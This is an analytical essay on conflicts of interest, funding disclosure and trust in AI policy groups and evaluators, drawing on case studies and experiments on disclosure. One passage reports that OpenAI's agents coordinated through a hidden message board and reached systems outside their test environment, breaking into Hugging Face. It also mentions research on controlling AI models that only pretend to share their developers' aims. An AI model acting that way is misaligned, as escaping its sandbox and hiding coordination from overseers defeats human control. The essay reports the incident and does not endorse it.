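Funding growth would be the easiest outcome to measure but the hardest to interpret, since a campaign for a pause might grow slowly because donors fear for their shares or because it is badly run. Comparing reports on the same model is better, because differences between models cannot explain the result. Anthropic's staff might still give to evaluators that were already mild, so researchers would also need to know how each group behaved before the gift.

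A fair test would also cover other companies. If a group with many Anthropic donors became less critical of Anthropic but stayed as critical of OpenAI and Google, its donors would be a likely cause. If it became less critical of all three, their models might have improved.

All of this requires groups to publish how much of their income comes from developers' employees. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds such as Daffy, so gifts from its employees may often reach groups under a fund's name. But recipients will often know who recommended the grant, and they could publish totals for each company without naming employees.

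### Holden Karnofsky's ties to two developers

The people who shaped AI safety funding have faced such conflicts of interest for years, mostly through family and friends. Karnofsky has worked for the field's largest funder, for a think tank and for an AI developer, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

| Date | What Karnofsky did | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Led Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and joined OpenAI's board | His engagement to Amodei and her brother's job at OpenAI |
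| March 2023 | Was on leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety | His wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but not their value |
| 2024 | Joined the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | His conflict of interest, and that he would have no authority over grants |
| January 2025 | Joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy | Nothing from the company until a reporter asked, though he had updated his LinkedIn profile |

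Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties behind its 2017 grant to OpenAI, but some critics objected to the grant for other reasons. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI benefited more from a respected funder's endorsement than from the money, while the funder gained a board seat. The seat gave Open Philanthropy a chance to influence OpenAI from within, but also a reason to hope the company would turn out well, which could make the funder slower to criticise it or to pay others to do so.

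In February 2023, readers of an online forum asked Karnofsky how he would handle his wife's shares while he worked on safety standards for AI companies. He replied on 22 March, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023), that she had made a pledge, which was not legally binding, to give 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said that he regularly disclosed the conflict of interest at the start of meetings, and that he might only give advice or decide he could not work on standards at all.

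In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares he was exposed to, if it affected them at all, but he acknowledged that this would not reassure everyone.

The claim about the shares is hard to check because a safety standard might cost Anthropic money but cost its competitors more, which could raise the value of the shares. Fortune (2025) reported his move to Anthropic, which the company had not announced. By early 2026 he was arguing for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down, which Transformer's critics took as motivated reasoning. His position may have been consistent, since someone can want every company to pause and still think it pointless for one to pause alone. But readers cannot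 know how much his job and his family's wealth influenced him, and he probably cannot be certain either.

He disclosed more than the field's rules required. Disclosure was also his easiest option, because he could not sell his wife's shares. Recusal, the remaining option, would have kept one of the field's most experienced people from working on the standards he wanted to improve. Carnegie was a compromise, because he could make arguments there but had no grants to award.

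### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for checking the safety of AI models, but he divested from it.

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while California's legislature was considering the bill. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require. The bill's opponents repeated the accusation.

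Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditing company, would not become one, and did not depend on the bill. It announced that Hendrycks would nevertheless give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, valued his shares at about $20 million and attributed the accusation to trolls.

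It was reasonable to accuse Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, because his organisation was promoting a safety law that might increase sales at Gray Swan, a company he partly owned. Gray Swan's assurances about its plans made the conflict less serious, but it could have changed those plans, and a law that created demand for audits would have given it a good reason to. None of this shows that Hendrycks backed the bill for money, and his willingness to give up the shares suggests that he didn't.

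Divesting ended his financial interest in the company's success, but he kept an advisory role there and another at xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, so some professional loyalties remained. He could have avoided most of the trouble by selling or announcing the stake before his organisation began lobbying. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September (Fortune, 2024).

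### Redwood Research and the Youth AI Safety Institute

Redwood Research is an outside group with these ties that has investigated a developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, they jointly investigated the incident and described agents that had coordinated through a hidden message board before reaching systems outside their test environment.

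Coefficient Giving granted Redwood $36.6 million for research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Coefficient made the grant eight months before the breach, so it cannot have been a reward for any particular finding. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook, so the grant gave Redwood no obvious reason to judge OpenAI leniently.

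Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, so a suspicious reader could worry that Coefficient favors Anthropic over OpenAI. Some people in the industry see it as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected that description when Smith raised it, and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the companies' rivalry. METR's participation also helps, since two groups with different funding rules are more convincing together than either would be alone.

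OpenAI's control over access may have mattered more than any grant. The company chose whom to invite, and investigators who hope to be invited again have a reason to be tactful. They would have that reason even if the government paid Redwood's whole budget, unless the law also gave investigators a right to enter.

The Youth AI Safety Institute has a more direct conflict of interest, because developers fund it themselves and it may comment on their products. SecureBio's safeguards for its paid tests, such as stating in every report who paid, would help here too. Several developers each paying a modest share would also have less influence than one paying for nearly everything, but they would still share an interest in avoiding rules that burden them all.

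TNW points to another problem with money from AI companies, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets. If AI shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny will fall too, perhaps just as companies under financial pressure start to cut corners. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, so a gift of shares worth $10 million at the opening price would have been worth about $7.9 million by then. Donors could protect evaluators from such swings by selling the shares first and paying several years of funding in advance, which would also make evaluators less anxious about renewal.

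## Does knowing who paid make people trust advice more?

Many groups that publish their funders hope this will earn them trust. Psychologists and economists have tested that idea for about twenty years, mostly with games in which one person advises another, or by asking doctors to judge research. People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest usually trust the adviser less, though in some settings they trust the adviser more. A change in trust does not necessarily mean that they make better decisions.

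Suppose an evaluator reports that a new AI model is safe and states on the first page that the developer paid for the tests. A Senate aide reads the report. The disclosure could change four things, which people often confuse:

- **Trust in the speaker:** whether the aide thinks the evaluator is honest and competent.
- **Belief in the claim:** how likely the aide thinks it is that the model is safe.
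- **Accuracy of the audience's judgement:** how close the aide's conclusion comes to the truth, and how good a decision the aide bases on it.
- **Conduct of the speaker:** what the evaluator writes, knowing that readers will see who paid.

Disclosing who funded a report can make readers more suspicious without making their judgments more accurate. For example, an aide who dismisses a correct report because of who paid for it has become more suspicious and less accurate.

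### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and listeners. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, listeners read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down a guess of its value.

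Listeners always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their listener was accurate, but others earned more when the listener guessed too high. Half of the listeners with these conflicted advisers saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the listener guessed. The other half did not know how their adviser was paid.

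Cain's dissertation also reports a follow-up with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers could see tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes, but listeners could not. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest, hidden | Conflict of interest, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
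| Coins: average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: listeners' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: listeners' earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: average advice (true average about $190,000) | about $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Houses: listeners' average estimate | about $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
| Houses: listeners' earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

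Disclosure made the advice worse in both experiments. To measure deliberate exaggeration, the researchers had also paid advisers to write down privately what they thought each jar was worth. On average, advisers suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when their conflict of interest was hidden and $7.10 above when the listener knew about it.

Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect a warned listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both motives in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

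The warned listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough. In the coin experiment, disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4, but the gap between the suggestions and listeners' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Listeners could not know how greedy their own adviser was, so they had to guess how much to correct for it.

People also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

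Cain acknowledges a weakness in the coin experiment. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and listeners whose advisers had a hidden conflict of interest did no worse than listeners with honest advisers. The loss in earnings from disclosure also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the increase in error was clear. The house experiment is more convincing because participants knew more about what they were judging, and marking down the advice brought them closer to the right answer. Listeners marked it down significantly more after a disclosure but still earned over a third less.

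Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same pattern with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. Advisers knew exactly how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and earned more if their listener guessed too high. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average when the conflict of interest was hidden and 92 dots too high when they had to disclose it. Listeners' guesses were 14 dots too high without disclosure and 100 dots too high with it.

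### Following advice that one distrusts

In these games the listeners never had to face their advisers. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes six experiments, with members of the public and students, that brought the two together. Each listener chose between two dice, each offering six prizes. One die was plainly better, and over 90 per cent of people preferred it when nobody advised them. The adviser got a prize only if the listener chose the worse die, and some advisers had to tell the listener this.

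| Setting | No disclosure | A third party tells the listener | The adviser tells the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | – | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | – | 75% |
| Third party compared with adviser | – | 53% | 75% |
| The same, varying what the adviser knows | – | 43% if the adviser is unaware, 60% if aware | 77% |
| Listener decides in private | 12% | – | 42% |
| Listener decides in front of the adviser, then may change in private | 21% | – | 71%, then 41% |
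| Adviser knows about a prize that the listener doesn't | 55% | – | 82% |

*Share of listeners who chose the worse die.*

Listeners who heard the disclosure trusted their advisers less but were much more likely to follow their advice. They still rated the better die as more attractive, so the disclosure had not changed their beliefs about the prizes. They said they felt uncomfortable refusing and wanted to help the adviser. The researchers compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, where it is awkward to say no once both people know what one of them wants.

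*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four more experiments, three of them about imagined medical visits. After an adviser disclosed an interest, listeners feared that turning down the advice would look like an accusation of bias, even when the interest was not financial.

The pressure fell when the warning came from someone else, and fell further when the adviser didn't know about the warning. Many listeners who had chosen the worse die in front of the adviser also switched once the adviser left. But these measures mostly removed harm that the disclosure had caused. Among people who decided in private, 42 per cent still chose the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 12 per cent of those who had heard none.

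An advocate who tells a senator over lunch that a donor badly wants a bill to pass may therefore be asking for a favour as well as giving a warning. A written note to the senator's staff would give the same information with less pressure. However, the stakes in these experiments were small, with no prize worth more than a $50 voucher, and people may be readier to give up a voucher for a stranger than a position on a bill. The researchers more than doubled the value of the prizes in one experiment without weakening the effect, but the stakes were still far lower than in a vote in Congress.

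### Advisers who can turn the money down

None of these advisers could avoid their conflicts of interest. Policy groups usually have some choice about whose money they accept, so the next experiments in *Nothing to Declare* are closer to their situation.

Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dots game with 101 new pairs and let advisers choose how they would earn their money. An adviser could take $5 if the listener guessed accurately, or $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. When listeners would not learn of the choice, 63 per cent of advisers took the option with the conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose it, only 33 per cent did.

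This time disclosure helped the listeners. The advice was 62 dots too high on average without disclosure but only 8 dots too high with it. The share of listeners who guessed within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Listeners who learned that their adviser had declined the conflict of interest also trusted the advice more than those who learned that theirs had accepted it.

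Advisers who declined the conflict of interest earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Most of those who declined gave ethical reasons. Advisers who accepted the conflict and had to disclose it did not exaggerate more than those who accepted it in secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel entitled to mislead when they have chosen the conflict themselves.

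A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share who accepted the conflict of interest was 39 per cent without disclosure, 16 per cent when it was compulsory and 23 per cent when it was voluntary. The gap between the last two figures is small enough that it may be due to chance, so voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. But the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew that they would. Real audiences are seldom told this. Build American AI's advertisements, for example, carry no notice that the group has declined to name its donors.

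METR's refusal of developers' money and Dan Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares in Gray Swan resemble the choice these advisers made. The experiments suggest that a disclosure rule would encourage more groups to make similar choices. But advisers in the dots game could switch to being paid for accuracy, which hardly any donor in AI policy offers. A think tank that turns down a developer's grant will probably replace it with money from a philanthropy that has its own views on AI, and it would have to disclose that money too.

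### When a disclosure sounds like a qualification

Disclosure can also increase trust in an adviser's expertise. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that when a blogger disclosed a conflict of interest, readers tended to infer that the blogger knew the subject well, and found the post more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

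Loewenstein, Sah and Cain note that some patients may take a drug company's payments to their doctor as a sign that the doctor must be an expert on its drugs. Disclosing an interest other than payment can also increase trust. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found that patients can trust a doctor more after hearing that doctors lean towards the treatments of their own specialty.

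Someone who reads that an evaluator has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily draw the same conclusion. They would be partly right, since developers are unlikely to keep hiring incompetent testers, and people who have worked inside these companies know things that outsiders don't. But those ties were disclosed as a reason for caution, and a reader who notices only the expertise will trust the evaluator more because of them.

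Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, treats this expertise effect and the pressure to comply as two separate ways disclosure can fail. The expertise effect influences people who read quickly, while the pressure leads people to give in even though they fully understand the warning.

### Doctors and researchers as readers

Legislators and journalists read policy papers as part of their work, so studies of how professionals read research may be a better guide to their behaviour than experiments in which people guess the value of a jar of coins.

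Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) randomly varied the quality and stated funding of drug trials and asked doctors to assess them. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, doctors recognised stronger methods and had more confidence in the trials that used them. But they had less confidence in trials funded by a drug company, and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Doctors marked down company-funded trials even when they were large and well designed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than who paid for it.

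The doctors were not clearly making a mistake, despite the authors' worry. A doctor who knows the Cochrane review's findings on manufacturers' trials has a reason to discount even one that looks rigorous. Discounting it too much would be a mistake, but the experiment could not measure whether the doctors did so, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the doctors' opinions.

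Other trials with doctors found little or no effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* tested 393 Dutch psychiatrists, about half of whom read an abstract that disclosed industry funding. The two groups gave almost identical credibility ratings, 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without. The psychiatrists rated an abstract with a positive result as less credible (4.29) than one with a negative result (5.10). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, which tested general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

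The most realistic experiment, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), took place at a working journal. It covered 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts sent to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' declarations of interest and others did not. Reviewers who received them gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the others. When the authors had a conflict of interest to declare, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85, a small difference in the authors' favour that may be due to chance.

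The reviewers said conflicts of interest were important and believed they could correct for them. Yet when the researchers asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers almost matched their real scores. John and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of disclosure. A doctor who reads several invented abstracts in a row, each with a different funder, will notice the funding and may guess what the researchers expect, while a reviewer with one long manuscript has many other things to think about.

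Citations, which reflect how researchers use one another's work over many years, show a slightly different pattern. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) examined more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals from 1988 to 2008. Articles with disclosed conflicts of interest had over two and a half times as many citations as articles whose authors declared none. This is probably because drug companies seek out the best researchers, so the raw comparison is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure.

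To get around this, the researchers made use of a change around 2001 and 2002, when many journals tightened their disclosure rules. They identified authors who disclosed a conflict of interest for the first time under the new rules, and tracked citations to an article each had published earlier. Citations to these earlier articles fell by up to 7 per cent relative to similar articles by authors who had nothing to disclose. A published article's quality can't change, so the drop probably reflects a change in what readers thought of its author. The drop was larger for review articles, which leave more room for opinion, and for less well-known researchers.

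A loss of up to 7 per cent is modest, and it came from specialists who follow each other's work closely. If policy readers behave the same way, disclosure would hurt a new AI policy group more than an established think tank with the same donor. Policy papers are also more like review articles than trials, because their authors choose which evidence to stress.

### Which outcomes moved

The experiments' results conflict less when the four outcomes are considered separately. A dash means that the study did not measure the outcome or did not isolate the effect of disclosure on it.

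| Study | Trust in the speaker | Belief in the claim | Accuracy of judgement or choice | Conduct of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, coins | – | No clear change | Worse | More exaggeration |
| Cain, houses | – | Advice marked down more | Worse | More exaggeration |
| *The Burden of Disclosure*, dice | Lower | No change | Worse | No clear change |
| *Nothing to Declare*, unavoidable conflict of interest | Lower | – | Worse | More exaggeration |
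| *Nothing to Declare*, avoidable conflict of interest | Higher for advisers who declined it | – | Better | Fewer conflicts of interest and less biased advice |
| Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, blog | Higher, for expertise | Higher | – | – |
| Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors | – | Lower | – | – |
| Dutch psychiatrists | – | No change | – | – |
| John and colleagues, reviewers | – | No change in quality scores | – | – |
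| Leuz and colleagues, citations | – | Lower, judging by citations | – | – |

In these experiments, disclosure improved accuracy only when it changed what advisers did. When listeners had the same biased adviser, they did not use the disclosure to reach better answers. Disclosure rules, however, usually rest on the hope that an informed reader will make the right correction.

Some other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps listeners directly. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these results often don't carry over to real life, because the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Discounting advice from a known liar is much easier than deciding what to do with advice from a sincere expert whose funding may have influenced which questions seemed worth asking. Most conflicts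 of interest in AI policy are of the second kind.

Cain has spent much of his career arguing that disclosure works less well than people expect, so he is not a neutral judge of his critics' experiments. His point still seems right for think tanks and evaluators, but it is weaker for a campaign that deliberately hides its sponsor.

### Telling people, and being found out

A group's funding can be disclosed by the group itself or by a newspaper investigation. *The Burden of Disclosure* partially tests whether the source of the news matters. Listeners who learned about the adviser's interest from a third party trusted the adviser no less than listeners who heard it from the adviser, but they felt freer to ignore the advice.

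However, the third party in that experiment never suggested that the adviser had hidden anything. Readers of an exposé learn both that the tie exists and that someone chose to keep quiet about it, and the second fact may do more damage. At least two child safety groups left a coalition in California when they learned that OpenAI was paying for it, although the company's support for the ballot measure was already public. One critic of FrontierMath likewise objected to Epoch's silence about OpenAI's money rather than to the money itself.

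These cases can't show how much less trust each group would have lost by disclosing its funding first. They are also skewed toward exposures that embarrassed somebody, because the press doesn't report an undisclosed grant if nobody cares about it.

Economic theory predicts that groups will disclose their funding even if no rule requires it. If audiences treat silence as a sign of bad news, every group except those with the worst news gains by disclosing. Sah and Loewenstein point out that this works only if people notice the silence. A voter who watches an advertisement, or an aide who skims a briefing, seldom wonders what a group has left off its website. Journalists and rival groups do, so a group that expects them to look has a much stronger reason to publish first.

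Volunteering unwelcome information may also earn some trust. Cain cites research in which company managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. An AI policy group might benefit in the same way from disclosing an awkward donor before anyone asked, though it could hardly expect much credit for disclosing one everyone already knew about.

### Legislators and reporters

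Most participants in these experiments were students, passers-by or doctors who dealt with an adviser once. A congressional aide may meet the same lobbyist every month for years, and a reporter who covers AI will soon know which experts exaggerate. Cain thought disclosure might work for people with this kind of experience, such as managers in government agencies, because they may know how much to discount the advice.

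Repeated contact is not enough on its own. Listeners in the house experiment had the same adviser four times and learned the true price after some of the rounds, but showed no sign of improving, though four rounds is very few. Cain also warns that advisers learn from experience, and may improve at persuading faster than listeners improve at resisting. For example, a lobbyist who has briefed fifty offices on a bill has had far more practice than any of the aides.

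Reputation and penalties seem to help. *The Burden of Disclosure* cites experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish a bad adviser, or when the two dealt with each other repeatedly and the adviser's reputation mattered. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which tested a version of the coin game where advisers had a reputation to protect, concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. If an advocate misleads an office, an aide can stop inviting them and turn to one of the many others in Washington.

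But a reputation for accuracy depends on someone eventually learning the truth. Players find out what was in the jar within minutes. If an analyst says that a licensing law would prevent a catastrophe, and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the law worked or the danger was never there. If Congress rejects the law, nobody can test an industry group's forecast that it would have driven companies abroad. Aides can check smaller claims, such as what a bill says, how a model scored on a test, or whether a company opposed an earlier draft. They will learn more about an advocate's honesty from those than from the predictions that matter most.

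Real funding disclosures are also vaguer than those in the laboratory. Listeners who read the note under the coin jar knew which way the adviser wanted to push them. Readers who see "supported by Coefficient Giving" or "supported by Google" can tell the direction only if they know what the funder wants, which can be complicated. Anthropic, for example, has paid for a campaign for safety rules that would bind it, so readers can't assume that developers always fund advocacy for weaker rules. The listeners failed to correct properly for the bias even when they knew its direction, so readers are unlikely to do better when they have to guess it.

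Legislators have some protection against the pressure to comply. They can listen to an advocate and decide later with their staff. They can also learn about some interests from public filings, such as lobbying reports, without relying on the advocate. But their votes are public, so the advocate will find out whether they agreed, and a donor's representative is harder to disappoint than a stranger with a die. Reporters have more freedom because they don't vote on what their sources want and usually write after the conversation has ended.

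Unlike the listeners in the coin game, both can ask someone else. *The Burden of Disclosure* argues that people are more likely to follow advice from an expert without a conflict of interest when they can easily compare several experts and see which of them have one. An aide can then use a disclosure to decide whom to ask next, without working out how far a grant has bent a paper's conclusions. An aide who has read a Coefficient-funded paper in favour of licensing can look for a critic with different funders, and an aide who has heard from a developer's lobbyist can do the same. For that purpose, a list of a think tank's main donors is more useful than a general statement that it values its independence, and listing a gift as anonymous doesn't help.

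## When does asking who pays become a means of attack?

A list of donors helps a congressional aide decide whom to ask for a second opinion. It also helps an opponent who wants a group to lose its donors, sources or audience. People who oppose stricter disclosure rules worry about this second use. Donors who expect abuse may stop giving, and a group with three employees may spend weeks answering questions that took a company's lawyers an afternoon to write. Once the argument is about money, few people discuss the bill itself. Recent cases in AI policy support some of these worries.

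### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2024 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI before leaving and starting a rival developer, xAI, sued OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI counterclaimed that he was harassing it. The case let OpenAI send subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to outsiders, and from August 2025 it sent them to nonprofits that had criticised the plan. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) counted at least seven recipients, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group Encode, which had three full-time staff, and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston.

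Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later posted the nine requests that the company had sent to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by the blogger thezvi, reprinted them. Five concerned dealings with Musk, and some of these also covered Meta, its chief executive and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth covered any bid to buy OpenAI. In the other three, OpenAI went much further. It asked for the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that legislators were still debating.

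Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to learn whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors".

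Who pays is a good question in this field, where two of the largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, had both invested in Anthropic. A list of Encode's donors would have helped answer it, but the SB 53 documents would mostly have shown OpenAI which legislators and former OpenAI employees Encode had been talking to. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. However, the company had asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a federal safety agreement or joined the EU's code of practice, which could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law.

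OpenAI could have learned much about Musk's role without subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation had told the company months earlier that it had no relationship with him. The Midas Project's tax filing showed less than $75,000 of income for the previous year, and Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, said Encode's brief already included funding information, though this may have covered only the brief and not Encode's whole budget. Page also said three other recipients had filed no brief in the case. Kwon said they were subpoenaed because they had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had, and because some were suspiciously new.

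Encode refused to hand over any documents. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded to the refusal. Kwon said the lawyers had been civil to each other and that the time for gathering evidence ran out before most of his questions were answered. So no court had to decide whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's donor list.

The search seems to have found little. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but he had announced that gift publicly. OpenAI also suspected a connection to Musk because the chair of a nonprofit called CANI lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reports that the company belonged to an elderly couple who had named it after the street's former name.

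The judges were also unenthusiastic about OpenAI's inquiries. In August 2025 the court said it was reconsidering its earlier decision to let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company, after seeing how much OpenAI had requested. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's part in it for the time being. In May 2026 Musk lost the case because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore did not need to consider who had funded OpenAI's critics or whether Musk's allegations were true. Musk said he would appeal.

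OpenAI's demands for documents burdened the nonprofits even though they did not hand over most of them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal coverage turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He had also promised confidentiality to former OpenAI employees who helped with *The OpenAI Files*, a report critical of the company, and full compliance would have given OpenAI their names. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

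The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that unsettled leaders of other nonprofits about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. A charity hoping for a grant from the foundation now has an extra reason to avoid criticising OpenAI.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon instead called the subpoenas routine. Five months later, OpenAI's coalition in California was emailing child safety groups without mentioning the company.

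### Senator Cruz and the British think tank

Politicians can use disclosure law in a similar way. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to request records on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Cruz argued that the Centre was breaking the law by not registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers political work done for a foreign principal (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited the Centre's comments on federal AI policy, its appearance at a Senate forum, its staff's meetings with policymakers in Washington, and a San Francisco conference it was hosting with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

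Cruz's question was partly fair. The Centre is a foreign organisation that tries to influence American policy, it collaborated on research with a British government body, and the Act's exemption for academic work does not cover groups that also engage in politics. But Cruz did not identify any instruction from the British government that the Centre was carrying out, or any foreign payment for its work in America. He also did not mention that Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had supported it.

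Cruz devoted much of the letter to the opinions of the Centre and like-minded people, which have no bearing on whether the Centre had to register. He described the Centre's concern about unemployment and inequality as "left-wing social policy", and wrote that people who warn about AI-generated disinformation want to control what citizens can say to each other.

The Centre called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and said it would cooperate if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*, Reuters). Garland left office in January 2025, and the next attorney general, Pam Bondi, soon limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution very unlikely. Even so, officials may avoid a group that a senator has accused of being an unregistered foreign agent.

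### "Anthropic allies"

In September 2026, as politicians and companies discussed putting outside evaluators inside AI developers, several writers attacked the people most likely to do that work. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, made the most elaborate argument:

1. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, his foundation, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months.
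2. Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety field.
3. Groups such as the evaluator METR and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists, would therefore suffer if Anthropic failed.
4. So METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

The last step is false, because METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, although it uses their models for free. The first step is worth checking, because Moskovitz and his wife have not said which nonprofit received their Anthropic stake, and private foundations list their investments in public tax returns. If Bass is right, groups that depend on Good Ventures have an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price.

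But Bass's theory would fit anything METR published. An alarming report would publicize Anthropic's powerful models and bring regulation closer, and a reassuring one would protect the shares, so neither can count as evidence for the theory.

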